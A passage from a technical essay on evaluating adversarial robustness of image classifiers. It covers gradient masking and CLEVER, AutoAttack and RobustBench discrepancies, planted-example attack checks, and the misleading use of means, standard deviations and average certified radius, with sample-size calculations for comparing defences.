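The rises of 77% and 82% on CIFAR-10 are harder to dismiss. They are far below 556% but larger than many published improvements. The temperature experiment covered only MNIST, and the averages have no measure of spread. Distillation may have had some real effect on CIFAR-10, or the new attacks may have missed the minimal perturbation by more on the distilled network.

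### Gradient masking and CLEVER

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are too small, too noisy or too misleading to guide an attack, although adversarial examples still exist. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) argued that masking can also inflate CLEVER, a score that runs no attack. CLEVER divides a margin by the steepest gradient it estimates from random points, so if masking makes those gradients too small, the score is too high.

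His example is a staircase function that rounds every input value to the next of $c$ levels per unit:

$$h(x) = \frac{\mathrm{ceil}(cx)}{c}$$

Rounding each pixel to one of 255 levels leaves a picture looking the same, and a network that receives the rounded picture is about as easy to fool as before. But rounding is a step function, flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at practically every random point. CLEVER would therefore treat the model as constant and give it the highest possible score.

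CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow also considered a staircase whose jumps are replaced by short, steep ramps. If the ramps are narrow enough, the random points that CLEVER samples almost never land on one. Rounding inside a computer can have the same effect in a network even if nobody meant to mask its gradients. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so an evaluator who gets a good score cannot tell whether the model is robust or the estimate has failed.

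Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who designed CLEVER, responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They compute CLEVER from logits, which avoids the vanishing probabilities of defensive distillation. Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies the margin and its gradient by 100 too, so the score stays the same. Sampling many points around an image should also make the estimate less dependent on a small region of misleading gradients.

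For staircases and similar layers, Weng and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from research on attacks. The evaluator runs the model with the staircase in place but computes the gradient as if the staircase passed its input through unchanged. This works because the rounded input is nearly equal to the original. They tried it on a large image classifier with two layers that mask gradients, one that reduced the number of colour levels and one that applied JPEG compression. On 100 images, the average scores were 19% to 28% lower than without these layers, so the masking no longer raised the CLEVER score.

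Weng and colleagues say that BPDA removes Goodfellow's concern. It largely does when the evaluator knows which layer masks the gradients and has a good substitute for it. But Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, points out that networks can also learn to mask their gradients during training, without any identifiable component that causes it. Weng and colleagues' reply offers no way to detect such a case, and Goodfellow's complaint was partly about the lack of a warning.

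### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If every team tunes its own attack, differences between published scores may come from the tuning. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, reduces this problem by running a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size (APGD), one searches for minimal perturbations, and one uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. A sample counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

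RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models mainly by tests with AutoAttack. Its CIFAR-10 list for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 gives each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has reported for it under a suitable attack. In April 2026, the two figures were identical for 83 of the list's 99 entries and differed by less than 0.4 percentage points for another 12. Agreement suggests that AutoAttack was strong enough, but for some models it may only mean that nobody has tried a stronger attack.

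Four entries lost more than two points. In three of them, researchers had added a component to a model that is also on the list, so we can compare robust accuracy with and without it:

| Added component | Without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the fourth-ranked model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
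| Stable neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse is an operation that developers insert into a trained network. It replaces internal signals close to their average with that average, to block small disturbances. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to improve the top-ranked model's robust accuracy by 1.57 points. When evaluators ran both versions of APGD with BPDA, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, 0.61 points lower than without MeanSparse. The second MeanSparse model went from an apparent gain of 1.01 points to a loss of 2.13.

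The first model's drop from 75.28% to 73.10% is larger than the gap between any two neighbours in the top ten, which is at most 1.51 points. MeanSparse would rank first if only AutoAttack were used.

The neural ODE block, a component that models the network's internal signals as a process in continuous time, shows a similar reversal. Its stronger evaluation added adversarial examples made for the model without the block, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with distilled networks. The score of the fourth entry, a network with an unusual activation function, fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after evaluators repeated the gradient-free attack 30 times. RobustBench has a column that flags potentially unreliable AutoAttack results. It flags the neural ODE model and the network with the unusual activation function, but neither MeanSparse model.

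### Warning signs

Readers can often spot a weak attack from published results alone, because some combinations of numbers are impossible for an attack that finds every adversarial example:

- Success does not reach 100% when the budget has no limit. An attacker with no limit could turn every picture into the same plain grey, which no model can classify.
- Success falls as the budget grows. A larger budget still allows every change that a smaller one allowed.
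- An iterative attack does worse than a one-step attack with the same budget, although it could begin with the same step and stop there.
- An attack that sees only the model's outputs does better than one that also uses its gradients.

Gomes adds a sign from the opposite direction: an iterative attack, or another strong one, does far better than a one-step attack. Iterative attacks normally have an advantage, but a very large one suggests that the gradient at the sample itself points the wrong way. He compared CIFAR-10 models under several attacks and used AutoAttack as the closest available approximation to true robustness. Five of his models show how the signs work in practice. The values are accuracies in percent, with a budget of 8/255 unless stated otherwise:

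| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD, no limit | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM at 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient clipping during training | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 4.0 | 39.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 39.0 |

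The first model's scores look sound because the attacks give similar results, and the stronger ones lower its accuracy slightly more. The second model classifies FGSM examples more accurately than clean images, and its accuracy rises to 88.5% when the FGSM budget doubles. It has learned to resist only the particular step FGSM takes and is not robust.

The last two models, both published defences, are harder to diagnose. Their accuracy is similar under PGD and FGSM, so these two attacks alone would reveal nothing odd. AutoAttack, however, lowers their accuracy by another 28 to 35 points. PGD without a limit reveals the problem for Adversarial Interpolation, which still classifies 4% of the images correctly, but Feature Scatter passes that check. An evaluation can therefore show few of these signs and still be badly wrong.

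### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues designed a more direct check. They alter the model so that every tested sample certainly has an adversarial example, then see whether the attack finds it. For each sample, the test goes as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the budget around the sample, and others exactly at its edge.
2. Run all of these points through the original network up to its last layer.
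3. Train a new last layer that separates the inner points from the edge points. If it cannot do so without error, skip the sample.
4. Run the original attack on the new model, starting from the clean sample.

The sample belongs to the inner class, so each edge point is an adversarial example within the budget. The test score is the share of samples on which the attack succeeds, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass. Most of the network stays unchanged, so whatever hindered the attack on the original network will probably hinder it in the test. The researchers also scale the new layer so that its logits match the original range, because some attacks fail when logits are very large or very small.

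Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. For one of these two, the original attack had found the planted example for only 4% of samples, because the evaluation code let part of the network keep adjusting to its inputs during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, that share rose to 100% and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence was designed to detect and reject adversarial examples, but the original attack had not targeted the detector. An attack on both the classifier and the detector cut the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

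Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly but pushed samples away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test cannot catch this error because the altered model makes no mistakes on clean samples. In the other, the test was too easy, since random guessing within the budget succeeded on more than 75% of samples. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a hard version of the test, easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, and then checking that random guessing does much worse. An evaluation must pass the test to be trustworthy, but a stronger attack may still exist even if it passes.

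### The attacks in the device study

Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues used a different budget for each attack, which makes the attacks hard to compare. But PGD had the largest budget, 0.6, so if all the budgets use the same norm, PGD could have made any change that FGSM made with its budget of 0.05. Against the adversarially trained model, FGSM succeeded in 27% of attempts and PGD in about 12%. If both attacks were run on the same inputs, PGD missed an existing adversarial example in at least about 15% of attempts.

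The distilled model has a similar problem, because the momentum iterative method did far better against it than PGD, with a budget no larger than PGD's. We can therefore compare the models by the most successful attack on each:

| Model | PGD success | Highest success of any attack | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88% | 88% | PGD |
| Distilled | 27% | 80% | momentum iterative method |
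| Adversarially trained | 12% | 27% | FGSM |
| Adversarially trained and distilled | 12% | 18% | momentum iterative method |

Distillation reduces attack success by 61 percentage points when measured with PGD alone, but by only eight when measured with the most successful attack. This resembles the history of defensive distillation, although the cause may differ. The distilled model's average loss gradient is only 7% smaller than the baseline's, so its gradients have not vanished on every sample. They could still be close to zero for most samples if a few large gradients keep the average up.

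Adversarial training looks better. Measured by the most successful attack, it lowers the success rate by 61 percentage points, or by 70 with distillation added. Much of this drop is probably real, because several iterative attacks all became much less successful. But each percentage in the table is only a lower bound on what a better attack could achieve, and the gap between FGSM and PGD shows that the bound for the adversarially trained model is loose. Gomes proposed the average size of the loss gradient as one measure of gradient masking, expecting it to be larger in masked models. This is the same quantity as loss sensitivity, which is about a third higher in the two adversarially trained models. Lower confidence could also explain the increase, so the increase is only a reason to test these models further.

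The Carlini and Wagner results are little help in judging any of the four models. One form of the attack succeeded in about 8% of attempts even against the baseline, although PGD had shown that adversarial examples exist in at least 88% of cases. Carlini and Wagner's own versions have no fixed budget and succeeded every time on the image classifiers they tested. They ran up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each search, so the low rate here could come from a much shorter run. It could also come from requiring the target class to win by a wide margin. Whatever the cause, an attack that misses at least nine in ten of the baseline's known adversarial examples is too weak to use for ranking the defences. The combined model's lead of 0.0001 under the $\ell_2$ form is meaningless for the same reason.

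A stronger evaluation would give all attacks the same series of budgets, tune them separately for each model, and count an attempt as successful if any attack succeeds within the budget. It would also raise the budget until success approaches 100%. Zimmermann and colleagues' test works on any network with a linear last layer, including most classifiers, so it could show whether PGD finds planted examples in the adversarially trained model.

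Checking the attack's strength matters most for the 5% gain in empirical robustness, because that gain depends on FGSM alone. FGSM takes only one step, so it may have missed adversarial examples for some of the inputs on which it failed.

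## Averages, medians and the spread across samples

Scores such as the minimal perturbation and CLEVER give one number per sample, so a study has to summarise hundreds or thousands of them. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues summarised their CLEVER scores with each model's mean and standard deviation, both of which are easy to misread.

### What the standard deviation describes

Some samples are easier to attack than others. For example, an odd picture of a ship may be closer than a typical one to the boundary between the model's "ship" and "car" classes. The standard deviation across samples measures how large these differences are. Unlike the standard error, it does not shrink as the evaluator tests more samples.

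For the baseline's targeted CLEVER score, with its standard deviation of 0.0363, we can work out the standard error only for assumed numbers of samples, because the real number is unknown:

| Samples | Standard error of the baseline's mean | Rise of 0.0022, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 0.0016 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 6.1 |

A proper test would use the standard error of the difference between two models, but the table shows how strongly the comparison depends on the missing sample size. The sample may well be small, because CLEVER is slow. In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) needed 18.6 hours to score 500 small pictures with as many batches and random points as CLEVER's designers had used. At that rate, 10,000 pictures would take more than two weeks.

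Charts often show each model's mean with a bar one standard deviation long on either side. Two models can differ in robustness even when their bars overlap. Overlap only means that some samples are easier to attack on the better model than other samples are on the worse one, which is true of almost any two models. Suppose a defence makes the minimal perturbation exactly 10% larger on every one of 10,000 samples, raising the mean from 1.0 to 1.1 and the standard deviation from 1.31 to 1.44. The bars overlap almost completely even though the defended model is harder to fool on every sample.

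A gain smaller than the standard deviation across samples may still be real. That standard deviation reflects differences in how easy the samples are to attack, which, unlike noise, usually persist when the evaluator repeats the measurement. The rise in targeted CLEVER is small compared with these differences, but that doesn't tell us whether the rise is real.

Samples also seem to matter more than the random seed used in training. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) trained networks for handwritten digits from five seeds, both normally and adversarially. They measured the distance from an image to the decision boundary, the surface where a network's answer changes, in the nearest direction and in others at right angles to it. The distances varied less across the five seeds for one image than across images for one seed.

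Paiton and colleagues judged this from box plots and give no figure for either spread, and their plot across seeds covers only one image. Based on this result, they used a single seed per model for their CIFAR-10 experiments. That is reasonable for comparing normal with adversarial training, where the distances differ severalfold. It is much riskier for a gain of a few percent, because even a small variation between seeds could exceed it.

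### The long tail in targeted CLEVER

A CLEVER score cannot be negative, but if the baseline's targeted scores followed a bell curve with their published mean and standard deviation, about 27% of them would be below zero. The scores must therefore be lopsided, with a long tail of high values.

We can even work out a minimum for the highest score, $M$. Every score $s$ lies between 0 and $M$, so $s^2 \le Ms$. Averaging both sides over all samples, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, gives

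$$\sigma^2 + \mu^2 \le M\mu, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \ge \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu} = 0.0218 + \frac{0.0363^2}{0.0218} \approx 0.082$$

At least one input scored nearly four times the mean. The standard deviation is also larger than the mean for the other three models.

Siedel and colleagues plotted the CLEVER score for each image. One of their CIFAR-10 models, trained on randomly altered images, had a mean $\ell_2$ score of 0.161, but most of its scores were close to zero. About 18% were invalid as lower bounds because an attack succeeded at a shorter distance, and these invalid scores probably accounted for much of the mean.

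With a tail this long, the mean can be far from the median, the value that half of the samples exceed. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues do not report medians. For illustration, we can assume that the scores are log-normal, a common lopsided shape in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. The median is then $\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\mu^2}$:

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Median, if log-normal |
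|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0218 | 0.0363 | 0.0112 |
| Distilled | 0.0239 | 0.0305 | 0.0147 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.0210 | 0.0243 | 0.0137 |
| Adversarially trained and distilled | 0.0240 | 0.0394 | 0.0125 |

Under this assumption, the adversarially trained model's mean is 4% below the baseline's, but its median is 22% above it. The model with both defences has the highest mean but only the third-highest median. The real scores may be distributed differently, so these medians are only illustrative. But we can't tell from the published figures whether adversarial training raised or lowered the score of a typical input.

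The distilled model's mean is 10% higher than the baseline's, but the average of its squared scores, $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, is 16% lower. If both models were scored on the same inputs, some high scores must have fallen while lower ones rose, so a few inputs with extremely high scores cannot explain the higher mean. For the model with both defences, the mean and the standard deviation rose by similar percentages. Raising every score by about 10% would have this effect, but so would many other patterns.

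### Ten samples with the same mean

Ten invented samples have minimal perturbations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.6 and 4.5 on a baseline model. Model A raises only the last value, to 5.5, while Model B raises every value by 10%.

| Summary | Baseline | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Standard deviation | 1.31 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Median | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.605 |
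| Share of samples above 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 60% |

Both models have a mean 10% above the baseline's. Model A's gain comes from one sample that was already the hardest to attack, and an attacker with any budget below 4.5 does equally well against Model A and the baseline. Model B improves on the baseline on every sample, and its median and share of samples above 0.5 are both higher.

The share of samples above a single threshold is a crude measure, though. It rises by ten percentage points for model B because one sample was exactly at 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, the share would be 40% for all three models and would not show model B's improvement.

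The median can also stay the same when a defence improves robustness. Suppose another defence raises the two lowest values, 0.1 and 0.2, to 0.4 and changes nothing else. The median stays at 0.55 and the mean rises by only 5%, but an attacker with a budget of 0.3 now fools the model on one sample instead of three.

### Robustness curves

A robustness curve shows the share of samples that a model still classifies correctly at each perturbation budget. It starts at the clean accuracy, where the budget is zero, and can only fall from there. An evaluator can draw the curve by running an attack at many budgets, or by finding each sample's minimal perturbation once and sorting the results. The second method requires an attack that stops as soon as the prediction changes. Siedel and colleagues found that the versions of PGD in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox continue until they use the whole budget,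 so they can't measure minimal perturbations.

Paiton and colleagues give enough values for CIFAR-10 to sketch two curves, based on the distances they measured for 100 images. The budgets are in the $\ell_2$ norm:

| Budget | Normally trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 36.3% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 2.7% |

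The curves cross at a budget between 0 and 0.1. Below that point, the normally trained model classifies more samples correctly, and above it the adversarially trained model does. When two curves cross, neither model is more robust at every budget, so a claim that one is better must include the budgets it applies to. Here the curves cross at such a small budget that the crossing matters only to someone who expects almost no attack. When curves cross in the middle of the range, the choice of budget can determine which model scores higher.

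Quantiles are points on the same curve. The median is the budget at which the attack fails on half of the samples, and the 10th percentile is the budget at which it fails on 90%. Which quantile matters depends on how people use the model. Under the 50% acceptance threshold in the device study, a rogue device needs a budget large enough to change about half of its inputs to the target class. That budget is the median minimal perturbation for those inputs and that target, and the mean could be much higher. If one successful input were enough, the smallest minimal perturbations would matter instead.

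The mean minimal perturbation is the area under the curve, if misclassified samples count as zero. Model A's curve is the same as the baseline's except for a strip between 4.5 and 5.5, where one sample in ten is still robust. The strip's area, 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1, is model A's whole gain. The mean gives this strip the same weight as an equal area near zero, even if no realistic attacker has a budget of 4.5.

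### The case against average certified radius

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that ranking certified defences by one such area, the popular average certified radius, has rewarded methods for neglecting the samples that are hardest to protect.

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier's predictions provably stable. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an input many times and returns the class that the original classifier chooses most often. If the classifier chooses that class with probability $p_A$ of at least 0.5, no change smaller than

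$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

in the $\ell_2$ norm can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, so $R$ is zero at $p_A = 0.5$ and grows without limit as $p_A$ approaches 1. Evaluators cannot observe $p_A$ directly. They estimate it from $N$ noisy copies, usually 100,000, and use a cautious lower bound. The average certified radius is the mean of $R$ over the test set, with zero for every sample that the smoothed model misclassifies.

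Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised a model and claimed to lead the field, and eight of those reported the average certified radius. Seven of the eight did not improve certified accuracy at every radius, so their claim depended on the average.

#### A trivial classifier

Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always predicts the same class can reach any average certified radius if the evaluator draws enough noisy copies of each sample. Noise never changes the prediction, so $p_A$ is exactly 1, and drawing more copies lets the evaluator certify a larger radius for every sample in that class.

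They compare it with a useful classifier on a dataset with two equally common classes, with $\sigma = 1$. The trivial classifier is right on half of the samples, while the useful one has $p_A = 0.9$ on all of them:

| Noisy copies | Trivial classifier | Useful classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, although neither classifier has changed. Beyond 200 copies, the trivial classifier stays ahead because the useful one can never exceed $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$, or 1.28.

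The theorem shows that a high average does not guarantee a useful model, but constant classifiers are unlikely to top the rankings on common benchmarks. With 100,000 copies, the largest radius that an evaluator can certify is about $3.8\sigma$. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a constant classifier would average about $0.38\sigma$, or 0.19 at $\sigma = 0.5$. The simplest real method in Sun and colleagues' comparison reaches 0.562.

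#### Sensitivity to easy samples

The second argument matters more in practice. Because $\Phi^{-1}$ is steep near 1, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy sample increases its radius from $2.3\sigma$ to $3.0\sigma$. On a hard sample, the same gain in radius would require raising $p_A$ from 0 to 0.76, and improvements below 0.5 add nothing. A training method can therefore raise the average radius by increasing $p_A$ on samples that the model already classifies reliably.

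Sun and colleagues found signs of this when they compared newer published methods with Gaussian training, which only adds noise to the training inputs. On CIFAR-10, the newer methods left more samples with $p_A$ close to 0 and more with $p_A$ close to 1. They also measured how strongly samples affect the model's parameters during training. An easy sample's effect averaged 0.45 times that of a hard one in Gaussian training and 4.28 times in CAT-RS, the published method with the highest average certified radius.

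#### Training without the hard samples

To test their explanation, Sun and colleagues changed Gaussian training in ways meant to favour easy samples. Partway through training, they permanently discarded samples whose $p_A$ was below 0.4 or 0.5. This removed 9%, 20% and 42% of the CIFAR-10 training set at $\sigma$ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, respectively. They then trained the model more often on samples with large certified radii, and searched for noise that would make it misclassify easy samples.

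Their method's average certified radii were 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844, against 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. The first two leads are tiny, and at $\sigma = 0.25$ their method averaged 0.5613 over three runs with different seeds, slightly below CAT-RS. At $\sigma = 1.0$ the lead is almost 4%, and the three runs differed by far less. Even a tie supports their argument, since a method that ignores part of the training data should not match years of work on robustness if the metric measures robustness well. On ImageNet, a larger image dataset, a simplified version recovered between 85% and 97% of the best earlier method's advantage over Gaussian training.

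The certified accuracies at $\sigma = 0.5$ show where the gain came from:

| Radius | Gaussian training | Sun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7% | 59.3% |
| 0.25 | 57.6% | 54.8% |
| 0.50 | 45.7% | 49.6% |
| 0.75 | 34.0% | 44.4% |
| 1.00 | 23.7% | 38.9% |
| 1.25 | 15.9% | 34.1% |
| 1.50 | 9.4% | 29.0% |
| 1.75 | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Average certified radius | 0.562 | 0.760 |

The areas under these two curves, summed in steps of 0.25, are 0.564 and 0.759, almost exactly the published averages. The curves cross between 0.25 and 0.50. The average rises by 35%, although the model's accuracy on unattacked samples falls by 9.4 percentage points.

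Discarding hard samples was not the main cause of that loss. When Sun and colleagues tried their changes separately at $\sigma = 0.5$, discarding alone left clean accuracy at 68.4%, and it fell to 63.4% or lower only in the versions that included the search for difficult noise. This suggests that the model would not have learned from many of the discarded samples anyway. The average is still a poor guide to accuracy at small radii, because it rose with every change whether or not that accuracy fell.

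#### What Sun and colleagues propose instead

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at a range of radii if all evaluators use the same certification settings, with the noise level $\sigma$ that works best at each radius. If the settings vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of $p_A$ across samples, measured with many noisy copies. One model is then better than another if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its samples has a $p_A$ above the threshold. Often neither model meets this condition. Sun and colleagues' own record-setting model was the worst in their comparison at $\sigma = 0.5$ for thresholds below 0.75.

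Readers can also convert this distribution to other settings without running the model again. Suppose a small device can process only 100 noisy copies of each sample, the allowed chance of error is 1%, and $\sigma$ is 1.0. A sample then needs a $p_A$ of at least 0.81 to be certified at a radius of 0.5. In Sun and colleagues' model, 31.6% of samples meet this requirement, so that is the expected certified accuracy.

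Sun and colleagues want researchers to stop using the average certified radius, though they acknowledge that the field has made real progress at large radii. Only part of their argument applies to other averages. The extreme reward for easy samples comes from $\Phi^{-1}$, which plays no role in measuring the minimal perturbation found by an attack. But any mean of a skewed score depends heavily on its largest values.

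### What averages are good for

Siedel and colleagues argue that the average minimal perturbation is a better measure than robust accuracy at one budget. They describe one model that withstands every perturbation just below the budget and another that withstands almost none. Both have a robust accuracy of 0%, but their average minimal perturbations are very different.

They found a similar case in practice. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, their normally trained CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 0%, and the model trained on randomly altered images had 1.4%. The average minimal perturbation was 0.0052 for the normally trained model and 0.0102 for the other. Both averages are far below the budget of about 0.031, so nearly every attack succeeded, and robust accuracy could not show that one model withstood changes about twice as large on average. The average minimal perturbation doesn't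 require choosing a budget in advance, and a change on any sample affects it.

The mean needs a value for every sample, including those on which the attack never fooled the model. Siedel and colleagues counted misclassified images as zero and gave unbroken images the largest distance found for any other image. For an adversarially trained model, 4% of images were unbroken. If the attack failed on the last sample in the ten-sample example, the evaluator would enter 1.6 instead of 4.5, and the mean would fall from 1.00 to 0.71. Model A would also get 0.71, so the gain would vanish. The median would remain 0.55, because it depends on which samples lie above it, not on how far above they are. The median is therefore safer when an attack leaves some samples unbroken, provided that they really are among the hardest to fool.

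### Adjusting for difficulty

The average also depends on which samples the evaluator chooses. In *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) took 100 random test images for each of two networks and split them into an easy half, with low loss, and a hard half. The average distance in the easy half was 2.2 times that in the hard half for a digit classifier, and 2.6 times for a CIFAR-10 classifier. A test set with slightly more easy images could raise an average by more than many defences do. Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison fairer, but Giraudon and colleagues warn that it remains weak if those images are unusually easy or hard.

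They propose dividing each sample's distance $r_i$ by a measure of how easy the sample is, computed from its loss $\ell_i$:

$$R_\nu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i}{g(\ell_i)}, \qquad g(\ell) = -\log\left(e^{\ell}-1\right)$$

If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, $g$ equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of that class. A sample with a probability of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6, and one with 0.6 has log-odds of 0.4. To have the same ratio of distance to log-odds, the first sample must withstand a change about 11 times as large. In two-class logistic regression, a simple linear model, distance is exactly proportional to log-odds, so every correctly classified sample has the same ratio.

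The proportionality held only roughly for their two neural networks, but the adjustment still helped. Afterwards, the scores of the easy and hard halves differed by a factor of about 1.2 for digits and 1.3 for CIFAR-10. The evidence is thin because each half had only 50 images and the researchers estimated distances by trying random directions, a much weaker search than a gradient-based attack.

More seriously, the adjusted score depends on the model's confidence. If we double all the weights of a two-class linear model, the boundary and every distance stay the same, but the log-odds double and the score halves. When Giraudon and colleagues compared a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one on 60 samples, the average distance tripled, from 2.4 to 7.1, while the adjusted score rose sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.49. Lower confidence may explain part of the larger rise.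 With more than two classes, a model can also classify a sample correctly with a probability below 0.5. The log-odds are then negative, and a longer distance lowers the score. The adjusted score may be useful for checking whether easy samples drive a result, but it should not replace the distances.

### Summaries to report together

Since each summary can miss a change that another reveals, a study of per-sample scores should report several of them:

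- the number of samples, how many the model misclassified before the attack, how many the attack failed to fool, and what values the evaluator entered for both groups
- the mean, with the standard deviation and the standard error labelled by name instead of a bare ±
- the median and a low quantile, such as the 10th percentile
- the robustness curve, or robust accuracy at several budgets, including any that matter for the intended use.

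For the ten-sample baseline, the figures would be a mean of 1.00, a standard deviation of 1.31, a standard error of 0.41 and a median of 0.55. A file with every sample's score on every model is best. A reader of the device study could use it to calculate the medians, check whether a few extreme inputs account for the 10% rise, and count the inputs on which each defence raised the score.

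## Comparing models on the same samples, and how many samples it takes

To judge whether one model really beats another, we need the standard error of the difference between their average scores. It depends on how much each model's scores vary and on whether we tested both on the same samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for tests of language models, but they apply to any robustness score that has a value for each sample.

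### Separate and paired samples

If an evaluator tests model A on $n$ samples and model B on $n$ others, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{separate}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{n}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations across samples. If both models face the same $n$ samples, the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each sample. The standard error is then the standard deviation of these paired differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which equals

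$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B}{n}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores. It is close to 1 if samples that are hard to attack on one model are also hard to attack on the other, and 0 if the scores are unrelated. When the standard deviations are equal, pairing with a correlation of 0.5 gives the same precision as doubling the number of separate samples. With a correlation of 0.8, it gives the same precision as using five times as many.

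In the ten-sample example, model B raised every value by 10%, which raised the mean by 0.10. If we treat its scores and the baseline's as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.61, much larger than the gain. If we instead subtract the baseline's score from model B's on each sample, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.041, about 15 times smaller. The error shrinks because subtraction removes the large differences between easy and hard samples, which have nothing to do with the defence.

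Both formulas treat the test samples as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. We need the standard error because a claim that a defence works is about inputs that nobody has tested yet. If we cared only about 10,000 particular pictures, counting the failures on them would be enough.

### Intervals for the device study

The distilled model's mean targeted CLEVER score is 0.0021 above the baseline's. The standard deviations are 0.0363 and 0.0305, so the standard error for separate samples is $0.0474/\sqrt{n}$, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues publish neither $n$ nor the correlation, so we have to assume both:

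| Independent samples per model | Separate | Paired, $r=0.5$ | Paired, $r=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0021 ± 0.0093 | 0.0021 ± 0.0066 | 0.0021 ± 0.0043 |
| 1,000 | 0.0021 ± 0.0029 | 0.0021 ± 0.0021 | 0.0021 ± 0.0014 |
| 10,000 | 0.0021 ± 0.0009 | 0.0021 ± 0.0007 | 0.0021 ± 0.0004 |

A difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if its 95% interval excludes zero. Equivalently, $z$, the difference divided by its standard error, is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 1,000 separate samples, the interval runs from −0.0008 to 0.0050, so the data would be consistent with anything from a slight fall to a 23% rise.

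The researchers probably scored all four models on the same inputs, in which case the paired columns apply. The distilled model learned from the baseline's outputs, so their scores are plausibly highly correlated. But CLEVER depends on randomly sampled points, and this noise lowers the correlation between any two sets of scores.

We can also ask how many samples a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Its power is the probability that it will find a significant result if the difference is real. For 80% power at the 5% level, the required number is

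$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{V}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference and $V$ is $s_A^2+s_B^2$ for separate samples, or the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the paired differences. Detecting a rise of 0.0021 takes about 4,000 separate samples per model, or about 850 paired ones if the correlation is 0.8. A study with 1,000 separate samples would miss it about seven times in ten.

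The same calculation for all six changes in CLEVER gives very different requirements:

| Change from the baseline | Size | Separate samples per model | Paired samples, $r=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, distilled | +0.0002 | 12,100 | 2,500 |
| Untargeted, adversarially trained | −0.0011 | 250 | 70 |
| Untargeted, both defences | −0.0004 | 2,200 | 480 |
| Targeted, distilled | +0.0021 | 4,000 | 850 |
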